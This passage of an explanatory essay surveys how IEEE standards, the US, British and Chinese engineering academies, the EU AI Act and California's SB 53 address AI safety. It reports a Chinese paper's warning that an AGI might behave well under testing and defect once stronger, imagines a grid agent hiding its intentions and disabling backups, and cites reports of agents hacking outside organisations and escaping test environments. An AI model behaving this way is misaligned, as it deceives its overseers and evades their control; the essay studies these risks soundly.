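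The follow-up project, IEEE SA's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, covers interventions when a system in operation behaves anomalously. IEEE approved the project in November 2024, and in June 2026 *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed the standard as forthcoming.

### Projects on AI models and agents

In September 2023, IEEE approved P3395, a project to develop a *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* for AI models. Its scope names catastrophic risks, covering "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's", and the standard is supposed to include a strategy for reducing them. IEEE Spectrum's contributors in 2008 would probably have considered "rogue AI" a subject for fiction.

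IEEE SA lists P3395 as an active project and shows no published standard from the working group. Under IEEE's usual time limit, the project has until 2027. Its scope leaves much undefined, and one of its four risks, an AI race, is hard to address in a technical standard. A race is a problem between companies or countries, and a developer cannot stop one by adding a safeguard to its own model.

On the same day, according to IEEE SA, IEEE approved P3396, a framework for defining and evaluating AI risk and safety. Other projects are narrower. P3419 will provide criteria for evaluating large language models, and P3394 will define how AI agents communicate with people and other software. P3462 is about preventing the use of generative models for child sexual abuse, and IEEE SA's *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* covers the risks organisations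 face when they develop or use such models. The P7999 series of projects is about giving organisations ethical oversight of their AI work, with separate parts on qualifying individuals and certifying organisations (IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development*).

In February 2026 IEEE approved P3953, a project to develop a standard on the safety and reliability of chatbots and similar products built on large language models. According to IEEE SA, the standard will not cover users who deliberately misuse these products to carry out cyberattacks, create weapons or spread disinformation. A company could therefore conform to the finished standard without addressing misuse, which is one of the two main routes to catastrophe. Other groups may take up misuse separately.

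### Who has a CertifAIEd mark

IEEE also runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd* lists four headings under which assessors can examine an AI system: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Safety is not one of them. An assessment can cover all four headings or only those relevant to the product (IEEE SA, *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*). The transparency criteria have up to three levels of detail, and assessors can adapt them to the product (IEEE, 2022).

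IEEE authorises individuals as assessors for two years at a time, according to IEEE SA's *Certificate of Recognition*. When the programme was still in development, *AI Certification* (2021) reported that companies would follow recommendations "in a checklist fashion" and that IEEE had not yet decided whether an auditor would check their applications. It also recommended separate marks for separate qualities, because customers can learn little from a single mark about what a product does well. IEEE has since provided assessors and separated the criteria, although it still promotes CertifAIEd as one mark.

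The first trial, at Wiener Stadtwerke, tested the programme on one AI application. The company is owned by the City of Vienna and provides more than two million customers with services including electricity and cemeteries. In a presentation published by Digital Austria (2022), it described the result as a "Case for Ethics" of about 150 pages. The evidence included system diagrams, screenshots, organisation charts, meeting minutes, role definitions and data analysis results.

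In November 2021, Vienna became the first city to earn the IEEE AI ethics certification mark, according to the news site ActuIA. IEEE SA's announcement, *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark*, presented the programme as useful where regulation was missing or as an addition to it. No frontier developer seems to have obtained the mark for its models.

The programme had also certified 167 people in 28 countries by November 2024, Business Wire reported. IEEE was then promoting a new specification that grades AI systems on six principles, including technical robustness and safety, instead of passing or failing them. Austria's national standards organisation separately certifies people who can support AI projects, using the ISO version of IEEE 7000 and parts of another standard on managing AI (CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism*).

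### Evidence that the standards work

Most of the published evidence for IEEE 7000 comes from people who helped create it. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) describes one of four trials of the underlying method, at a start-up that offered medical consultations by video. Students found 54 ways the service might violate somebody's values and 63 values it might promote. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. A count of harms does not measure how serious they are, and finding a harm does not prevent it. The start-up's managers had already settled the purpose of the business and were reluctant to change it.

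A trial with Yoma, a UNICEF platform, was more encouraging. Its chief technology officer said the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would "definitely use it again". This is only one person's view, but he had experienced first-hand how disruptive the method was.

Spiekermann and Winkler also reported an experiment with the shop's tracking system. Students who had read a standard list of ethical principles named privacy as the main concern. Other students hadn't seen the list but had visited the shop and talked to elderly customers, and they recognized that helpfulness was important. Spiekermann and Winkler concluded that such lists can bias people. The visit could explain the result equally well, since only the second group had talked to customers.

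There is less evidence for IEEE 7001. The worked examples were fictional, but researchers have used the published standard to decide what a service robot should tell people during an experiment (*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*). The experiment shows that designers can apply the standard, but it does not show that the standard prevents accidents.

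A common criticism of standards like these is that a company can complete the process, produce a 150-page file documenting it, and still build a harmful product. *AI Certification* raised a version of this objection when it called for the programme's requirements to be more closely connected to the programme's aims.

Spiekermann and Winkler respond that IEEE 7000 continues after the paperwork is done. Requirements can include measurable thresholds, and the company can keep using the Value Register after launch to check whether the expected benefits and harms appear. If something unexpected happens, the team can start a new analysis. This guards against empty paperwork, but the company sets the thresholds, and a company under pressure to release a product can set easy ones.

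Winfield and colleagues made a different argument for IEEE 7001. They accepted that systems that learn might score badly, but thought this was a reason to assess them, because a low score exposes what nobody can yet explain. However, a company with a low score has little reason to publish it.

### What a developer can leave undone

If the coding agent's developer followed all three standards carefully, it would have a ranked list of values, detailed logs and a safe way to halt the agent. It might still not know whether the agent could break into a bank or help someone design a pathogen, because none of the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe covers a system's capabilities. IEEE's description of 7009 does not mention testing for them either. Under IEEE 7000, a stakeholder could raise the danger and the team could design controls against it, but only if someone involved thought of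 it and the company's leaders ranked it high enough.

IEEE 7001 also leaves a gap when a developer uses an agent only inside the company. The developer could apply the standard, since its own engineers count as users, but it would choose the transparency level itself, and no level limits which computers the agent can reach or how many copies can run at once. Under the draft's rule for compliance, a developer could comply by giving its staff a manual, even if it used a powerful new model for its own research without testing it for dangerous capabilities.

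## 2015 to 2026: the national engineering academies

Engineering academies, unlike IEEE, write mainly for governments, which could require developers to test their models. Between 2015 and 2026, the academies of the United States, Britain and China all published work on the dangers of AI, but they focused on different ones.

### The US academy and the brain

The US National Academy of Engineering (NAE) first approached the subject as an opportunity. On 15 February 2008 it announced fourteen "grand challenges" for the twenty-first century, including reverse-engineering the brain. Modha (2008) reported in *Reverse-engineer the brain* that the academy's reason was the promise of great advances in health care, manufacturing and communication from combining engineering with neuroscience. According to *Is it Time to Reverse-Engineer The Brain?*, an international committee had been meeting since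 2006, the public sent in ideas for a year, and more than 50 reviewers checked the conclusions.

The committee's fourteen challenges, as listed in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, included preventing nuclear terror and securing cyberspace, alongside affordable solar energy and clean water. None was to keep control of intelligent machines. Roysam, Shain and Ascoli (2009), in *The Central Role of Neuroinformatics*, called reverse-engineering the brain the grandest challenge. That work remains unfinished, and AI developers have built their systems without it.

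### Machine learning as an unreliable part

The NAE works with the US academies of science and medicine as the National Academies. Their most detailed study of AI safety is *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, published on 22 October 2025. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded a great deal of research on catastrophic AI risk, paid for the study. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee, and Thomas Dietterich, who had written about the risks of AI with Eric Horvitz in 2015, was a member.

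This was a consensus study, so it represents the National Academies' official position on the questions the committee had to answer. That gives it a much firmer status than *Ethically Aligned Design*.

The committee defined safety as protecting people, property and the environment from physical harm. It concentrated on machines such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and mainly found that machine learning is not yet reliable enough for them. The best program it cited for recognising objects in photographs was right 97% of the time. Engineers commonly expect a safety-critical system to fail no more than once in a billion, so the program's error rate was about 30 million times that limit. The comparison is rough, because a car has to detect an obstacle without necessarily naming it correctly, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

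The committee proposed building a safe system out of unreliable parts. Suppose a car has six detectors, each of which misses 3% of obstacles, and it brakes if any one of them detects an obstacle. If the misses are independent, all six will miss fewer than one obstacle in a billion (0.03⁶ ≈ 0.0000000007). But real misses are rarely independent. Heavy snow can obstruct several sensors at once, and six detectors trained on similar pictures may all fail to recognise the same unusual vehicle. The committee therefore suggested combining different kinds of sensor, such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

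It also called for researchers to improve the individual parts. A program should estimate how uncertain it is about each case, so that the system can fall back on something else when the uncertainty is high. It should detect cases outside its training, such as an X-ray showing a disease absent from that data. Engineers should be able to trace a mistake to its cause, and small disturbances in the input should not substantially change the result.

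These demands are hard to meet because of how developers make the programs. An engineer normally writes a specification for each part and tests the part against it. With machine learning, the training examples take the place of the specification, and they seldom include enough rare events. The committee thought foundation models, the large general models behind today's chatbots, could be useful in safety-critical work but wrote that their performance "falls short of safety standards". These models produce made-up facts and answers that match what users seem to want to hear, and people can deliberately manipulate them.

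Most of the study is a research agenda, but the National Academies also called for new standards, regulations and testing methods. They wanted an independent body to analyse accidents and near misses, and someone to enforce upgrades to systems already in use. A car maker, for example, would have to correct a known fault in cars it had already sold. The committee wrote mainly for researchers, and no government seems to have turned these proposals into rules.

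In a separate note, the committee excluded the wider subject of "AI safety", which it associated with concerns including privacy, fairness, economic inequality and security. It did not list loss of control, which is odd in a study funded by Open Philanthropy. The committee added that the subjects it excluded were not necessarily unimportant. It also acknowledged that chatbots can cause harm, but did not focus on them. The study therefore gives developers of general models little information about whether their models would help someone build a weapon.

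### The US academies and frontier AI in 2026

The National Academies dealt with the most capable models more directly in June 2026, in a short publication on cybersecurity. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises its argument that frontier AI reduces the time and skill an attack requires, so attackers will probably benefit first. Defenders could gain the advantage later if they use AI to find and repair weaknesses continuously instead of checking occasionally. Developers can delay the spread of these capabilities by restricting access to their best models, but the publication predicted that they would spread worldwide anyway and that security would depend more on making other systems harder to break into.

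A family fund paid for this work, which the Academies call a "rapid expert consultation". Such a consultation has less authority than a consensus study because it represents only its authors' views and contains no policy recommendations. One author, Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, warned that security would keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless companies had an incentive to provide it.

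In September 2026, when AI risk was dominating the headlines, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) described the Academies' cybersecurity work and their studies of AI in biotechnology, employment and scientific research. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said the Academies were looking for ways to explore how AI could be "pursued and applied safely". Neither Shubin nor Kearney took a position on whether people might lose control of AI. The biotechnology study and the cybersecurity consultation do address misuse, so the Academies have covered part of catastrophic risk through work on individual fields.

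The government has also asked for advice on protecting AI systems from attack. The National Academies' *Securing AI systems* describes a meeting that the National Science Foundation requested to identify research priorities in this area. Security matters for catastrophic risk because a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, but even a perfectly secure model can do something its developer didn't intend.

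In a lecture on 9 November 2026, the NAE's president, Tsu-Jae Liu, recalled that Roman engineers often had to stand beneath their arches while workers removed the scaffolding. According to Brown University's *To stay competitive, America needs more engineers* (2026), Liu said that organisations such as the NAE and IEEE were now responsible for setting and enforcing standards of professional conduct, and that this would matter more as AI systems with physical bodies became common. The NAE has no such power over the profession, and Liu spent most of the lecture on persuading young people to become engineers.

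### Britain: who is responsible for an autonomous system

The Royal Academy of Engineering held an event on autonomous systems in June 2015. The event summary, *Innovation in autonomous systems* (2015), has chapters on what such systems could do, the markets for them and Britain's position. The academy had raised hard questions about liability in 2009, and it returned to them in 2019 through the National Engineering Policy Centre. The academy leads this partnership of 43 professional organisations, which together represent 450,000 engineers, though the centre's publications do not necessarily reflect the views of all those engineers.

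The partnership asked members of the public, engineers, officials and regulators what they expected of autonomous systems, which led to the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Safety and ethics of autonomous systems* (2020). The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Engineering Policy Centre identifies challenges for the development of autonomous systems* lists six difficulties. Engineers needed new ways to verify what a system could do, along with standards and codes of practice that would change as they learned more. Regulators of different industries had to work together. Somebody had to settle who had authority over a system, who was liable for it, and whether its benefits justified the risk. Companies should involve the public before deploying a system, and design teams needed a way to resolve ethical questions openly.

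Nick Jennings, who chaired the working group, said that engineers had generally learned to automate processes safely, but that handing over complex decisions was a new problem. The examples were self-driving cars, nuclear maintenance robots, long-distance shipping and medical diagnosis. The group did not write about systems that might resist their operators.

The partnership then produced a paper on transport and, in April 2022, held a workshop on how international technical standards could help regulate autonomous systems. The Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on the workshop in March 2023. In the Academy's *Academy comments on new AI white paper*, Jennings welcomed the five principles in the government's white paper on AI regulation, released that year, and said they "chime with messages from" the partnership's work. His comment is the best British evidence that a government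 listened, but it is not very strong, because many organisations were already recommending safety, fairness and transparency, and officials could have arrived at the same principles without reading the engineers' work.

### The academies at the AI Safety Summit

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The week before, it had announced a new institute for AI safety. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Natasha McCarthy, a policy director at the academy, welcomed the institute and called for action on "real short-term risks", misuse and "longer term, systemic risk". There is no sign that the academy had proposed the institute.

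After the summit, the Royal Academy of Engineering issued the *UK national academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit* with the British Academy (humanities and social sciences), the Royal Society (science) and the Academy of Medical Sciences. The four academies called it crucial to address both AI's immediate effects and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival. They also promised to champion comprehensive safety standards.

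An engineering academy had signed a statement that treated existential risk as serious, though only in one clause. The four academies did not estimate the risk or propose anything specific to reduce it. They emphasized near-term risks more, partly because these could make people lose trust in AI and slow its adoption. In the same week, the engineering academy also warned that a shortage of engineers could hold back Britain's AI ambitions, according to CIR Magazine's *Computing skills shortage could stymie UK's AI ambitions*.

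The Royal Academy of Engineering's later work has mostly been about using AI well. By November 2026 its *Engineering Responsible AI* listed work on AI's environmental impact, its use in the health service, public discussions around the country, and trials of AI products. None of the listed projects is about losing control of advanced AI. McCarthy had argued in an interview for the academy that engineers already have well-established methods for making things safe, from cars to major construction projects. The US committee's findings suggest that this was too optimistic, because many of those methods depend on specifications and predictable parts that machine learning does not provide.

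### China: from AI 2.0 to the risks of AGI

The Chinese Academy of Engineering has been closer to national policy than the other two. In the mid-2010s the computer scientist Pan Yunhe led its "AI 2.0" programme, which contributed to the plan for "new-generation" AI that China's State Council issued in July 2017. This is the clearest case among the three academies of a government taking up an academy's ideas about AI, but the plan mainly aimed to make China a world leader in the technology. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that China saw the research under its national plan as moving toward general AI.

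In March 2019 the academy began a large consulting project on keeping new-generation AI secure and under China's own control. The Chinese word for "secure", *anquan*, covers both safety from accidents and security against attackers, and the project was equally broad. *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021) is about making online content meet political, legal and moral requirements, which in China includes censorship. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2021) is about detecting attacks on networks.

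The project also paid for the paper *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which the academy's journal published in June 2021. In it, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warned that people might face major security risks once AGI arrived. The seven authors came from Peking University and included Gao Wen, a member of the academy, and Huang Tiejun, a leading researcher on brain-like computers. Publication in the journal did not make the paper the academy's official position.

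The researchers first raised the difficulty of explaining what a model is doing, because people cannot confirm that a system they can't explain is still pursuing the objective its designers gave it. They also worried about ordinary software and hardware faults, citing a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for its computer to handle. Their remaining concern was "uncontrollability of consciousness", the possibility that an AGI might design its own rules for improving itself, do this faster than people could, and move far beyond human understanding.

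Liu and colleagues proposed assessing a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. Ability would reach a critical point when a computer could design intelligence without human help. Motives would be harder to judge, because a system that obeyed people while it was weaker than they were might stop once it was stronger. Nick Bostrom had called this the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in early tests would be poor evidence of later behaviour, because an AGI could adopt different strategies in different situations.

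Their countermeasures fall into two stages. During research, developers should:

- improve the underlying theory and make models easier to interpret
- limit a system's actions with explicit rules, monitor it, and interrupt it if it departs from human values
- standardise model designs, training methods, datasets and security guarantees.

Once AGI is in use, they recommended:

- guarding against deepfakes, design errors and malicious components from other suppliers
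- choosing the system's motives before it becomes more capable than people
- giving it human values
- cooperating internationally and training more specialists.

The advice on motives came largely from Bostrom. One option was to write down exactly what the system must do, but the researchers pointed out that an AI told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles. Another was to give the system very modest aims. A third was to start with a system whose motives were already acceptable and make it more intelligent, though its motives might change along the way. The last was to give the AI a process for working out the right values rather than a finished list.

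Teaching values through rewards seemed feasible to them, but they doubted that it would reproduce values that had taken millions of years to evolve. They thought this would require simulating a whole human brain. The NAE had wanted to reverse-engineer the brain for medicine and industry, and much the same task, no closer to completion, reappeared here as a safety measure.

The researchers often tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, which the argument doesn't require, as IEEE's superintelligence committee had shown in 2016. They also called for standards that would guarantee the security of AGI, but could not say what a developer would have to do to meet one. Their point about testing was much better, and it raises a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify advanced AI by observing its behavior.

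They wrote that if AI reached an intelligence explosion, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". They wanted AGI to serve people passively and not to learn on its own initiative. They thought Chinese researchers had paid too little attention to the subject, but acknowledged that some of their colleagues considered AGI decades away. There is no clear evidence that the Chinese government adopted their countermeasures.

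### The appeal to the Royal Society

On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, sent an open letter to its president, Paul Nurse. They expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and what it meant for humanity. Mathematicians among them urged the society to declare an emergency. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026).

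The letter expressed its signatories' views, not the society's. It still put pressure on an academy from within, and engineers have not made a comparable public appeal to the Royal Academy of Engineering. No engineering academy appears to have responded. Kearney's account of the US Academies' work appeared eight days after the letter and did not mention it. An academy that wanted to declare an emergency would also have to decide what to ask the government to do, and the three engineering academies had prepared very little advice on that.

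### Three views of one power grid

The National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026) describes a workshop that was due to discuss in October whether autonomous grid operation was realistic. Such operation could mean, for example, that an electricity company lets an AI agent run part of the grid without waiting for human approval. The Royal Academy of Engineering advised the British government on AI in energy in November.

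An engineer following the US machine learning study would test the agent as a component, checking how often it made dangerous mistakes, whether it detected unfamiliar conditions, and what would take over when it was uncertain. If the agent could not meet the required failure rate, the company would need enough independent protection around it to make the whole system safe.

On the British academy's advice, the company would first ask whether the agent needed so much autonomy. The Royal Academy of Engineering argued in its energy response that AI should improve particular decisions and bring measurable benefits, and that greater autonomy was not a goal in itself. The company would also have to check the agent throughout its working life. Under the 2020 proposals, it would decide in advance who could overrule the agent and who was liable for a blackout. The academy treats AI mainly as a tool,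 and sees the difficulty as using it responsibly.

Liu and colleagues would worry that the agent had behaved well only because it was being tested. The US approach has little defence against this. An agent that was hiding its intentions would not report that it was uncertain, and backup systems designed for accidental faults might not withstand an agent that was trying to disable them. The US committee's methods would at least catch many ordinary failures, which are the most likely causes of a blackout with the systems available today. But if an agent were capable enough to deceive its testers, the company would have only the Chinese warning to go on, because none of the three academies offers a test for hidden intentions.

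## 2021 to 2026: how voluntary standards enter AI law

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which leaves much of the engineering detail to technical standards. Following a standard could help a company satisfy the law, but only the three European standards organisations recognised by EU law, CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI, can write standards with this legal status. This put IEEE at a disadvantage. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that make it easy to adopt international standards. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards came directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's from IEC, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. IEEE's best option was to persuade ISO and IEC to adopt a standard first, as they did with IEEE 7000.

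### How a harmonised standard works

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much accuracy is enough.

On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to fill in these details, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard. Companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume they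 meet the legal requirements it covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If a harmonised standard exists, the company can run the prescribed bias tests, record the results and claim the presumption of conformity. It may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. If there is no standard, it has to decide for itself what counts as adequate testing, and regulators may disagree. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity, without an outside inspector.

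Some of the missing details are not really technical. For example, providers must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but engineers have no special authority to decide what the public should accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer such questions. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards organisations tend to prescribe processes, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome.

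### How IEEE's standards measured up

Before the Commission made its request, its research centre looked at what IEEE could contribute. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) examined five IEEE standards, some still in draft, and three sets of criteria from the certification programme that became CertifAIEd. Two experts reviewed each document separately, then agreed on scores for how fully it covered the relevant articles of the proposed Act. Other experts compared the most promising documents with the work of ISO and IEC. They considered three standards especially valuable.

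| IEEE standard | What fitted the Act | What fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 7000, ethical design | It turns concerns about a particular product into requirements that engineers can trace and test | It mainly covers the design stage, whereas the Act requires risk management throughout a product's life, and it leaves the choice of values to the company |
| P7001 (draft), transparency | It gives specific guidance on recording an AI system's decisions, which other standards lacked | It asks for only some of the information users need, and has little on how people can intervene in a running system |
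| P7003 (draft), algorithmic bias | It covers the sources of bias thoroughly, and was well ahead of similar work at ISO and IEC | It needed more concrete methods for measuring and treating bias |

The upper levels of the transparency standard require a system to explain its decisions. The Commission wanted established methods that any provider could use, but Soler Garrido and colleagues warned that methods for producing explanations were still experimental.

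The assessment was favourable overall, and IEEE SA still cites it as recognition of its work. But the researchers judged the standards against rules for high-risk systems, so their praise is weak evidence that the standards suit general AI models. By October 2026 the Commission had not made any of the three a harmonised standard.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what an auditor checks

In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO has similar standards for quality and information security.

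To meet the standard, an organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and put people in charge of carrying it out. The organisation then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, and chooses controls to deal with them. It must compare its choices with a list of 38 controls in an annex and justify leaving any out. It must then monitor the results, audit itself, report to its leaders and correct whatever has gone wrong.

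A company that wants a certificate hires an outside auditor, who reads its documents and then interviews staff and samples records to see whether they follow the documents. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

If a developer's policy is to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, the auditor might pick one model, ask for the test report, and check that the right manager approved it and that staff dealt with any problems found. But the auditor would not normally repeat the tests or judge whether the questions were hard enough. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how much help a model may give, so the developer sets its own. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's model refused to help with a pathogen and the other's gave detailed instructions.

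Several frontier developers hold a certificate, but it may cover only one part of a company, and the company may release several models between audits. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has organised its AI work and keeps records, which would help an investigator after an accident, but it is not evidence that a particular model is safe.

The same weakness caused a dispute in JTC 21. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large US technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management standard under the AI Act. Hallensleben objected that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The Commission objected that the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a recruitment firm using the ISO definition could weigh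 the harm from a biased program against the profit from selling it.

The committee agreed to go through the subject line by line, following the international text where it fitted and departing from it elsewhere. The dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year. The result was EN 18286, a standard for the quality management systems that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI. It includes rules on documentation and on controlling a product throughout its life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

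### Missed deadlines and the law in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver all the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the key standards would be ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several members of JTC 21 warned this could undermine consensus. The objection was serious because a standard's claim to legal force depends partly on how widely it is agreed.

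Partly because the standards were late, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approved amendments in June 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the delay as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The amendments took effect on 27 July, days before most of the rules for high-risk systems would have applied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers those rules excessive, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

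As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

- The general date of application was 2 August 2026, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began that day.
- The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing will apply from 2 December 2027.
- The rules for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028.
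- EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard under the Act on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The others were still in development later that month.

States adopted the boiler code after ASME had finished it. European legislators instead passed their AI law before anyone had written the standards, so they had to postpone the law when the engineers were late.

### Who writes the standards

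CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 came from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

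The count missed many of the committee's members, since the Commission said it had more than 200 experts. The researchers saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants have more reason than most to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, which could have inflated their share. Better evidence comes from the few countries that publish who sits on their national committees. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry, and in Britain only two of 89 came from civil society.

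These national committees matter because national delegations cast the votes in JTC 21. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, while the trade union and consumer groups that receive EU funding to take part have no vote. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". IEEE ballots have some protection against this because no interest category may fill more than a third of a balloting group.

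When the group presented its figures to the Commission, officials acknowledged that industry had a majority. They called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical" and said civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws. The European Commission (2025) added that several of its officials were following the committee's discussions, which was more involvement than usual.

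The Commission's view has considerable merit, because the people who build AI systems know which tests are practical and where the systems tend to fail. A committee without them would probably write rules that nobody could follow. Boiler makers likewise sat on the committee that wrote the boiler code. But technical knowledge justifies including companies but not giving them a majority, and it is less relevant when the committee has to decide how much discrimination to tolerate. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw similarly said that the process worked well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety, but had serious shortcomings for fundamental rights.

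Some companies also benefit more than others. Small firms can rarely spare an engineer for years of committee meetings. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including Mistral, and reported unbalanced participation in the committees and too little time to comply.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot force them to change. On 27 November 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

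### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk systems, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Separate rules in the AI Act have applied to the developers of these models since August 2025, and the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that July to help them comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the developers had private workshops with the chairs, while others had only a supporting role.

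By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

The safety chapter covers developers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. Signatories must write a safety and security framework and apply it to each of these models. They must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing control of the model. For each risk they must decide in advance what level is acceptable, test the model, add safeguards, and not proceed if the risk remains too high. They must generally use independent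 evaluators. They must also protect the model from theft, send the EU's AI Office a report on it before release, and report serious incidents, in some cases within two days.

The code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. For example, a board committee might oversee the risks of a new model, the executive in charge of the project might own them, a risk officer might monitor that executive, and an internal auditor might check all three. Signatories must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. According to the report, other safety-critical industries already have similar practices.

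The code is much closer to what IEEE's superintelligence committee wanted in 2016 than any published IEEE 7000 standard is. It lists loss of control as a risk, requires developers to test what a model can do, and applies before release. But developers still set many of their own risk thresholds, and following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law, which companies that refuse to sign must satisfy by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the law up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

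Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, but that it was unclear whether the AI Act covered models that escaped from a testing environment. This is presumably because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. If it does not apply, Europe's rules will have a gap during testing, when a developer knows least about its model.

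### California's SB 53

California took another approach in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

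Developers must also explain how they handle catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. ACM's code had urged its members to speak up but could not protect them from retaliation.

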